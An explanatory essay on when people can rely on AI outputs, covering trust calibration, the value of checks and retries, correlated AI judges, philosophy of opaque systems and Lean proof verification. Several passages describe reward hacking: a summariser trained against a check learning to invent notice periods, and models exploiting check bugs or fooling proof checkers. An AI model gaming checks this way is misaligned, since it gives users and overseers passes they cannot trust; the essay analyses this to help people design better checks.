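People can learn from a tool's mistakes only if they see some. A tool that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting all of its first 20 answers right, and one that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance. A new user who sees 20 correct answers in a row therefore has little evidence about which tool she has, even though the less reliable one makes five times as many mistakes.

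She must also notice the mistakes. If she spots only 5 of the 20 wrong answers in the 100-answer example, the system will seem 95% accurate when it is 80% accurate. The five she spots are likely to be the obvious ones, so she learns little from them about the other 15. Feedback can also come late. The café owner might not discover that a summary misstated her cancellation rights until she tried to leave the lease a year later. By then, the company may have replaced the model, and what she has learned about the old one may no longer apply.

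Undertrust can be even harder to correct than overreliance, which causes problems that people may eventually notice. Someone who rejects a right answer and moves on never finds out that it was right, and someone who has stopped using a tool will not see it improve.

Underreliance is common enough to matter. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quizzes. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and then got the question wrong. This happened more often than following an incorrect suggestion, but it doesn't show that the students were too sceptical overall, because if ChatGPT was usually right, they had many more chances to ignore a good suggestion than to follow a bad one.

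### What has helped people discriminate

Researchers have had mixed success in helping people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and classed the interventions as helpful in seven, harmful in five, and without a clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not apply to people who use AI in their jobs.

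Telling people *where* a system fails looks more promising than telling them that it sometimes does. Blanchard and colleagues report that a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In contrast, when Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the situations in which an AI tended to go wrong, people caught more errors and relied on it more appropriately in three different kinds of task. Such a description gives them a reason to reject some answers and keep the rest. Someone has to find the failures before they can describe them, however, and the description may become wrong when the model changes. (Links to sources can also help, if people open them.)

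People can also learn to be selective about which questions they ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*) randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither, and analysed 592 responses. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change, though a general loss of trust would probably have reduced that too. The trial measured only what people said they would do, so it does not show whether they could recognise a wrong answer.

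Practice may matter too. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how language models fail and gave pupils practice in judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

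Workshop pupils used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, and 74.4% of the good ones, compared with 79.2%. A useful aid should reduce the use of poor prompts more than good ones, as happened here, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. There is stronger evidence that workshop pupils responded differently to the answers. They distinguished more sharply between answers to good and poor prompts when judging correctness, and after using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group.

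The researchers could not randomly assign individual pupils, so timetables determined which whole classes attended the workshop. They also excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. If those pupils were less diligent than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. Two days is also a short time, and nobody has yet shown that the pupils kept the habit.

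## What a passed check shows

People who judge AI answers by reading them accept many wrong ones. A check can do better, but only if wrong answers usually fail it. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are right, and a check passes 665 of the right ones (95%). The value of a pass then depends on how many of the 300 wrong outputs also get through:

| Share of wrong outputs that pass | Right outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Chance that a passed output is right |
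|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 665 | 150 | 82% |
| 10% | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 665 | 0.3 | 99.95% |

The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *s* the share of right outputs that pass, and *f* the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that pass. Then:

chance that a passed output is right = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of outputs that are right and pass, and the denominator is the share of all outputs that pass. In the first row, that is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.150), or 82%.

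Rejecting right outputs makes a pass less reliable, but not by as much as accepting wrong ones does. If the check in the second row passed only half of the right outputs, an output that passed would still have a 92% chance of being right, though the other half of the right outputs would be discarded.

How far to trust an output that passes also depends on the system's own accuracy. On problems so hard that the system gets only 10% right, the check in the second row would pass almost as many wrong outputs as right ones. A vendor who advertises that a check "catches 90% of errors" has therefore not given buyers enough information to decide how far to trust a passed output.

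The false-pass rate also depends on which model made the errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared programs that 17 AI models had written for the same short coding problems. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

That doesn't make the stronger model's programs that pass any worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that programs that passed such tests were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them, because weak models write many more wrong programs. But a false-pass rate measured on one model may be badly out of date for its successor.

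### Trying again until something passes

If a check passes 1% of wrong answers, a system that submits 200 independent wrong answers has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. A system that makes this many attempts will therefore usually get a pass even on a problem it cannot solve.

Retrying does no such harm when every attempt at a problem has the same good chance of being right. Under Iyengar's version of the formula, the first answer to pass is then as likely to be right after fifty attempts as after one. The harm comes from hard problems that would have produced no answer without retries.

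Suppose a system gets 90% of its attempts right on 50 problems and can never solve another 50. The check passes 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. With one attempt per problem, about 43 answers pass, and 99% of them are right. With up to 200 attempts per problem, about 93 answers pass, but only 54% of them are right.

It therefore helps to know how many attempts a pass took. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to re-mark mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check. The experts rejected 28% of the passed answers when the first pass came on the second attempt, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth.

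Stroebl and colleagues calculated how many attempts a model should make at writing a program. They gave the model credit for each correct program and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the check. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties, it could be zero, meaning the user would do better not to use the model at all.

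### Optimising against a check

Random errors pass a check by chance, but if developers train a system on the check's results, it learns to produce outputs that pass, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose developers reward a lease summariser whenever a checking program finds a notice period in the summary. At first, few wrong summaries pass, because the summariser rarely invents a notice period. But inventing one always earns the reward, so after enough training it may do so for every lease that has no cancellation clause. The false-pass rate measured at the start would then no longer apply. If all 300 wrong outputs in the first example passed this way, a passed output would have a 69% chance of being right, slightly worse than the 70% for an unchecked output.

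*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect with two scoring models. One stood in for human judgement, and the other, an imperfect copy of the first, served as the target. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell as optimisation against the copy continued. The 2022 paper found a similar relationship between the two scores whether the researchers trained a model on the copy's scores or just picked the highest-scoring of many answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer is therefore also a form of optimisation, even though it doesn't change the model.

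Even rare errors in a check can do great damage if a system can find and repeat them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in training. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a system could learn to trigger sometimes stopped its progress or made its real performance collapse. They recommend measuring a check's errors on the outputs of the system in training and deliberately trying to fool the check.

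### Second opinions with the same blind spots

Suppose two checks each pass 10% of wrong outputs. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong outputs pass both, and an output that passes both has a 99.5% chance of being right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, that chance stays at 96%, the same as with one check, despite the extra work.

Asking one AI model to review another's work often comes closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while chance would produce a third. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. A reviewer that makes the same mistake as the writer will mark it as correct, and AI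 judges in this study did overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

The problem remains in much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

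Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the estimate is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test may make the judges look a little worse than they were, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed on many of the questions.

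A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Adding more AI reviewers sometimes helps. Iyengar compared one AI judgement with the majority of nine. On mathematics problems, the extra judgements did not help, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges. On hard science questions, the extra judgements raised the share of problems with a correct final answer by up to 4.8 percentage points. Only testing the judges on questions with known answers could have shown which would happen.

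Choosing a reviewer just because it is different doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors, but a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. A different kind of check is usually a better choice. The café owner who reads the lease itself may make mistakes, but she has no reason to make the same ones as the summariser.

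### When a pass justifies reliance

A passed check justifies relying on an output if it meets five conditions:

1. It tests the right thing. A lawyer who confirms that a cited case exists has not tested whether the case supports the argument. Even a proof assistant cannot tell whether the formal statement it checks is the one a mathematician meant, as Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, point out.
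2. It rarely passes errors. The relevant false-pass rate is the one for the current system's mistakes, and it must allow for the number of attempts.
3. It is independent of the system. A check loses much of its value if it shares the system's blind spots or if the system has learned to exploit it.
4. It covers the case at hand. If the café owner checks the cancellation clause, she has learned nothing about a penalty on page nine.
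5. Someone has carried it out. A link to a source checks nothing if nobody opens it.

A check that meets these conditions can make an unreliable system useful. If a system gets only one output in ten right and the check has a false-pass rate of 0.1%, 99% of the outputs that pass are right. Freer and Subramanian make the same point about Lean, where the AI that searches for proofs can be complicated and unreliable because a small, independent program checks each finished proof.

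### When a check is worth its cost

Let *V* be the value of using a right output and *L* the loss from using a wrong one. Someone who uses every output unchecked gains *aV* − (1 − *a*)*L* on average. Someone who uses only those that pass gains *asV* − (1 − *a*)*fL*, minus the cost of checking. Subtracting the first from the second shows that a check is worth making if it costs less than:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*L* − *a*(1 − *s*)*V*

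The first part is the loss that the check prevents by catching errors. The second is the value it destroys by rejecting right outputs.

Suppose the café owner's summariser is right about cancellation terms 90% of the time. A wrong summary would cost her $3,000, and rejecting a right one would cost her $200. If she reads the clause herself, she will catch 95% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of right summaries. Her five-minute check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.95 × $3,000 − 0.90 × 0.02 × $200, or about $281, per summary.

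A lawyer who charges $400 to confirm the same point would cost more than the check could save. If the person using the summary has already read the clause and the summary has passed, the summary has a 99.4% chance of being right, and the lawyer's opinion on that point is worth less than $17.

Even a free check can do harm. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a check catches 90% of its errors but also rejects 20% of its right outputs. If accepting a wrong output loses $100 (*L*) and a right output is worth $100 (*V*), the check prevents an average of $4.50 in losses per output but throws away $19 of value. This loss shrinks if someone can quickly review rejected outputs, because a wrong rejection then wastes only the time spent on the review.

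Sometimes it is better to throw an output away without checking it. Suppose a system is right 5% of the time, a right output is worth $100, a wrong one costs $1,000, and the check is the one with *s* = 95% and *f* = 10%. Using only the outputs that pass would still lose about $90 per output checked. Doctors have long used similar reasoning. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor should rule out disease without testing when its probability is below the lower threshold, and start treatment without testing when it is above the higher one.

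The cost rule requires a realistic value for *a*, and hype can inflate it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who decides how long to spend looking for an error in an AI draft. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worth the time only if at least about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below that, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

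In this model, if the worker believes the tool makes a tenth as many errors as it does, she spends about 12 minutes less on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because more errors get through. This assumes she still does some checking. If she believes it makes ten times as many errors as it does, she loses only seven minutes.

Lijo also tested an inflated accuracy claim on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The reviewer was a single model working to stated costs, so people might respond less strongly. But the test measured whether an exaggerated claim led to accepted errors, which most experiments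 on framing did not.

### Why some work is cheap to check

Checking a completed sudoku takes seconds, while solving one takes much longer. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on AI training, contrasts this with two other tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. In practice, a programmer can run a set of tests in seconds and a lawyer can open a cited case in minutes, but a clinical trial may take years.

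An answer is easy to check when it comes with evidence that someone can inspect directly. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of large prime numbers. Proving that a number is prime can take a lot of computing, but the computation can produce a short certificate that others can check quickly. The article also notes that showing that something exists is usually easier than showing that it doesn't, because a searcher who finds nothing may not have looked hard enough. The café owner can confirm a cancellation right by finding one clause, but she must read all eleven pages to confirm that the lease contains no hidden penalties.

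People can also make checking easier in advance. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests takes work, but each new answer then takes almost no effort to check.

Whether an AI tool saves work depends largely on how much work it takes to check its outputs. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can pay for itself even if staff review every output, provided that reviewing is much cheaper than producing, as it is when copying details from documents into a database. The tool saves little if a reviewer has to think through the whole decision again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a theoretical model to predict that the cost of producing work with AI will fall faster than the cost of human checking, and that firms will come under pressure to use unchecked outputs.

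Checks that are easy to run also make AI systems better, because developers can use them to reward right answers automatically during training. The essay on verifier's law predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, although they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right, a run of solved mathematics problems is weak evidence that a model can choose a business strategy, and a poor strategy is also harder to recognise than a failed proof.

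Their evidence includes a test described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after trying them on poor data, and had answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

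## Whether reliability is enough when the system is opaque

A reader can check an AI summary of a lease against the lease itself, but many AI outputs are harder to check. A doctor who asks a program for a chemotherapy dose cannot look up the right dose, and nobody can trace how the program reached its answer. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that the program is usually right can justify believing that answer.

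Only some kinds of opacity can be removed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes three sources of opacity that the researcher Burrell identified: secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of the system. Publishing the code can address secrecy, and training can address users' lack of knowledge, but neither helps when a network does too many calculations for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process *essentially* opaque, because human beings could never know everything in it that bears on the result. Engineers can read every number in a neural network and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

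Developers could build a second program to explain the first, for example by highlighting the parts of a mole that led a network to diagnose skin cancer. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) object that the doctor would then need a reason to believe that the highlights show what the network really used, and that a third program to check the second would raise the same question. They consider such explanations useful evidence, but not enough on their own.

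### Computational reliabilism

Their alternative starts from reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likelier that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma then extended it to medical AI. The argument has four premises:

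1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results.
2. A computer program can be such a process even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. Evidence from outside the program can show that it is reliable.
4. The methods that supply this evidence must be reliable too, and people need reasons to think so.

If all four hold, the doctor can be justified in believing the dose without knowing how the program calculated it.

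Goldman's theory does not need the fourth premise, because on his view a reliable process justifies belief whether or not anyone has shown that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek add the premise because the original theory cannot explain why scientists test their programs. They admit they cannot say where the chain of checks ends.

Even when a program is opaque, tests can show that it solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Researchers can also check whether differently built models agree. In one comparison, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, but one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the epidemic's timing than about its size. Even the agreement on timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because both simulations started from the same conditions, and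 an error in those would have affected both.

The past successes and failures of similar methods also count, as does expert judgement. Durán and Formanek think expert judgement is usually weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, though it matters more in climate science, where data for testing are scarce.

### Reliable on which cases?

A program can be reliable in one hospital and unreliable in another. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as accurate in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. The disagreements don't prove the program was wrong, but they do mean that a Danish hospital could not assume the American results would hold for its own patients. Durán accepts that some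 programs are only locally reliable.

Durán also discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell photographs of people convicted of crimes or wanted for them from photographs of people with no convictions. It scored an AUC of 0.954, so given one photograph from each group, it would rate the one from the first group as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán argues that nobody would be justified in believing its classifications, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that can't be seen in a face. Anyone applying computational reliabilism should therefore also check whether a program fits established science and has survived scrutiny by other people.

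A plain reliabilist could reject the network more simply, because the test never showed that it was reliable at the job that matters. About 40% of the 1,850 photographs showed criminals. Suppose a classifier classified 95% of each group correctly, and police used it on a population in which one person in a hundred was a criminal. About five in every six people it flagged would not be criminals.

### How much evidence is enough?

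Durán points out that developers can raise a test score by choosing convenient data or settings, so even an impressive result may be weak evidence. Computational reliabilism also gives no rule for combining a good test score with, say, an expert's doubts. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say they never meant their list of evidence to be complete or ranked, and that better evidence supports more trust. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell the doctor when she has enough evidence. A test on patients like hers is more useful than a general endorsement, because it gives her an error rate to weigh against the harm of a wrong dose.

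Suppose testers have shown that a lease summariser is reliable, but the café owner using it has never heard of the tests. Goldman's theory suggests that she is still justified in believing the summary. Internalists disagree because they think justification depends on reasons the believer can access. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends a view of this kind, in which knowledge requires reliability and reflective knowledge must also meet standards such as explicit argument.

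In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out that the two camps can agree about a system that people have tested and know to be reliable, because an internalist can accept the test results as a reason to believe the output. They disagree only when a system is reliable but the believer has no evidence that it is. For someone deciding whether to sign a lease, the internalists seem right to ask whether she has that evidence. If she knows nothing about a summariser, she can't tell whether it is reliable, so her trust would not be warranted in the causal sense either.

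### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022) thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that no familiar kind of justification explains why.

Duede thinks a good record on test data is not enough. Networks with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use, and in some fields unusual cases are so common and varied that any test will miss many of them. Since nobody can read the rule a network has learned, scientists can rarely predict where the network will fail.

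People relied on telescopes and thermometers long before they understood them, because a steady physical process connected the instrument to the world. A Geiger counter has the same kind of connection, since radiation necessarily sets off an electrical charge in it. A computer simulation has no such connection, but scientists know which equations it solves and when its methods apply. With a trained network, scientists have neither the physical connection nor knowledge of the principles behind its answers.

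Duede argues that the comparison with experts also fails because nobody can examine a network's reasons for its answers, if it has any, the way mathematicians can examine a proof. A physicist can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof because mathematicians can check it. Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which may come from experiments on the networks themselves.

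The thermometer comparison is the weakest point in this argument. Early users learned the thermometer's limits by testing it, and people can test networks too. Duede would answer that mercury will expand tomorrow as it did today, while a pattern learned from one hospital's scans may fail when the hospital buys a new scanner. That difference is real, but it is a reason to keep testing the network, and Durán's theory already requires more than a good past score. Duede also accepts that opacity does not matter when scientists can verify an output independently, so his argument applies mainly to outputs like the chemotherapy dose, which the doctor cannot check directly.

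### Who answers for the result?

Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, and many philosophers think this requires trust in their colleagues' honesty and care as well as their skill. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust its designers, who do. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI leaves scientists with nobody to trust in this way, because no one understands the system well enough to take full responsibility for it.

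One of Koskinen's examples is a small, colourful printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Its designers had a theory about why it worked, but the reason is not entirely clear. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake.

Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque programs, but says it leaves out responsibility. Some philosophers might reply that a scientist and her AI form a single thinker, and that people already rely on their memories without knowing how memory works. Koskinen answers that "I remember it" is not sufficient proof in science. Scientific claims need a justification that others can examine, and an opaque system may be unable to provide one.

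A better reply is that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. Koskinen could say that an engineer can explain the scanner, but a hospital can still name someone to answer for how it tested a network, which patients it uses the network on and what it does after a mistake. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts stress tests, public debate and other challenges to a system as evidence for its reliability. These arrangements cover much of what Koskinen wants, though nobody can vouch for every choice in the network.

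### Is checked reliance still trust?

If the doctor checks every dose, it is odd to say that she trusts the program. Ferrario and Loi define full trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring *because* one believes it is trustworthy. They describe four doctors using a medical AI:

| Doctor | Grounds for believing in the AI | Monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Long use and knowledge of its typical errors | Little | Well-founded trust |
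| Careful | Believes it works well under supervision | Much | A good opinion, but little trust |
| Naive | Colleagues' casual praise or a pleasant interface | Little | Unfounded trust |
| Sceptical | None, having just started the job | Much | Little or no trust |

On this account, a patient might prefer the careful doctor to the trained one. Ferrario and Loi note the apparent paradox that the public can trust medical AI only if it trusts doctors not to trust the AI completely. The patient is trusting the doctor and the AI as a pair. An explanation of the AI's output can make the pair more reliable by helping the doctor catch errors, even though it doesn't make the AI itself more accurate.

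Other philosophers say that people can only rely on machines, never trust them. Durán and Pozzi's (2025) survey, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, reports that many accounts treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. A friend who reveals your secret has betrayed you and owes you an apology, while a car that won't start has only disappointed you. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, experts use a less demanding definition, in which trust means giving an AI system discretion over a particular task. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* discusses another option, "indirect trust", which means trusting a system because one trusts the people who develop and regulate it.

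Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". People can trust machines if trust means expecting a system to do a job while accepting the risk that it won't, but not if trust requires goodwill. As the stricter view correctly holds, a program cannot owe a patient an apology or compensation, so some person or institution has to. But a doctor deciding whether to rely on a program's recommended dose needs the same evidence under either definition.

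Even with good evidence, a doctor still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable program predicting that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the doctor should weigh a highly reliable AI's output together with her own reasons, rather than let it replace them. If she knows that a patient's kidneys are failing and the program had no access to that information, she has a good reason to question the dose. Lange adds that weighing the evidence keeps experts in practice.

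### Relying on other people's checks

Most people will never test a medical AI or a lease summariser themselves. They can still be justified in relying on one, much as the physicist is justified in relying on the mathematician. The physicist may know that the mathematician is well regarded and that other experts have reviewed the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who says that such a chain of authority must end with someone who "possesses the necessary evidence". (Almost everyone who accepts the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is relying on the people who ran the computer checks on it.)

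The people who pass on an opaque system's answers usually know how it performed in tests, but not why it gave a particular answer. For example, they can tell a patient that a dosing program gets 3% of doses wrong for people like her, but not why it recommended her dose.

The café owner doesn't have to repeat a test of the summariser, but she needs some reason to think that the testers were competent and honest, and that they tested leases like hers. It also helps to know who paid them. Suppose a café owners' association hires a lawyer to compare 500 summaries with the leases, publishes the method and every error, and sells no software. Without knowing any law, the owner can see that the association gains nothing from a flattering result and that its members will complain if the report misleads them.

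A chain of trust can look sound even if nobody in it has the evidence. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients probably trusted her because they assumed she had been to medical school. The naive doctor makes a similar mistake by trusting an AI because ten colleagues praise it, if they are all repeating what one salesperson told them.

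An advert can make the same claim as the association's report, but it is much weaker evidence, because the firm profits if people believe the claim whether or not it is true. Suppose half the summarisers on the market are good, and that 90% of firms with good ones and 80% of firms with bad ones advertise high accuracy. By the formula for a passed check, seeing the advert raises the chance that a summariser is good from 50% to only 53%. If the summariser instead passed an independent test that 95% of good ones and 10% of bad ones pass, the chance would rise to 90%.

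Large companies have this problem too. IBM presented Watson for Oncology as more objective and accurate than oncologists, but Durán cites reports that many of its claims were exaggerated.

Adverts are more informative where regulators punish unsupported claims, because firms with bad products then have more reason to avoid making such claims. An advert can also point to an independent test. If the owner reads the test and finds it covered commercial leases like hers, she has a good reason to rely on the summariser. She would have had the same reason if she had found the test without the advert.

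## Mathematics: proofs checked by computer

A café owner who relies on a published test of a summariser has to trust the people who ran it. Mathematicians have long had the same problem. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains that nobody can personally check every result that new work builds on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. With Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, an author writes the proof as computer code and a program checks every step. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check instead of trusting the people who ran it.

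### How Lean checks a proof

This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that if natural numbers *a* and *b* are both even, then *a* + *b* is even. The other three lines are the proof. A number is even if it equals some number added to itself, so the second and third lines name those numbers *r* and *s*, with *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*. The last line gives *r* + *s* as the number that equals *a* + *b* when added to itself, and uses `omega`, a routine that comes with Lean, to check the arithmetic.

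Lean expands these lines into a much longer proof in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It then passes this proof to the kernel, a small program that checks each step. If a fault in `omega` produced a bad step, the kernel should reject it. If the last line had *r* instead of *r* + *s*, `omega` would have found no valid argument, and Lean would have reported an error.

The kernel therefore checks a professor's proof the same way it checks one from an AI that has already failed a thousand times. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes even the part of Lean that prepares proofs for the kernel as untrusted by design. As long as the kernel has no bugs, its false-pass rate is zero.

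Having one computer program check another's work is less circular than it may sound. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the two programs work very differently. A language model is statistical, while the kernel applies fixed rules literally, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Lean's reference manual still advises caution. It separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This strict classification is sensible because a model rewarded for proofs that pass may learn to exploit a gap in the check.

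### Four questions about a checked proof

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, lists four questions to ask before accepting a Lean check as a reason to believe a theorem.

The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. The code still compiles because it only defines the statement, without proving it.

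Anyone could disprove this false version in a line or two, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. Someone careless might then announce that an AI had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

A typo can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If it required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the claim would be true because it covered no cases, and a model could prove it at once.

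A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero in the Fermat example immediately. Other statements are much harder to read because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, does not yet contain all the definitions they need. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the post's author has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the most unusual groups.

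According to the post, the proof itself is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The proof does rule out omissions, because if the list left out a group, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if the theorem is only that every finite simple group appears on the list, adding groups that don't belong would leave it true, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

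The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process it all without errors. This can be difficult for big projects. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the post's author tried to compile its 13 million lines and quickly ran out of memory. They refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

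The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists several ways that code can fail to prove the intended statement. An author can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it, or give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to some other claim. Code can also skip a step with the command `sorry`, or add a false assumption as an axiom. Another command lists the axioms a proof depends on, and a finished proof should use none beyond Lean's three standard ones.

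A tool called comparator automates much of this. According to its page on Reservoir, a site that lists Lean packages, it compares a file containing the agreed statement with one containing the proof. If the comparison succeeds, the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and has passed the kernel. People then need to read only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is.

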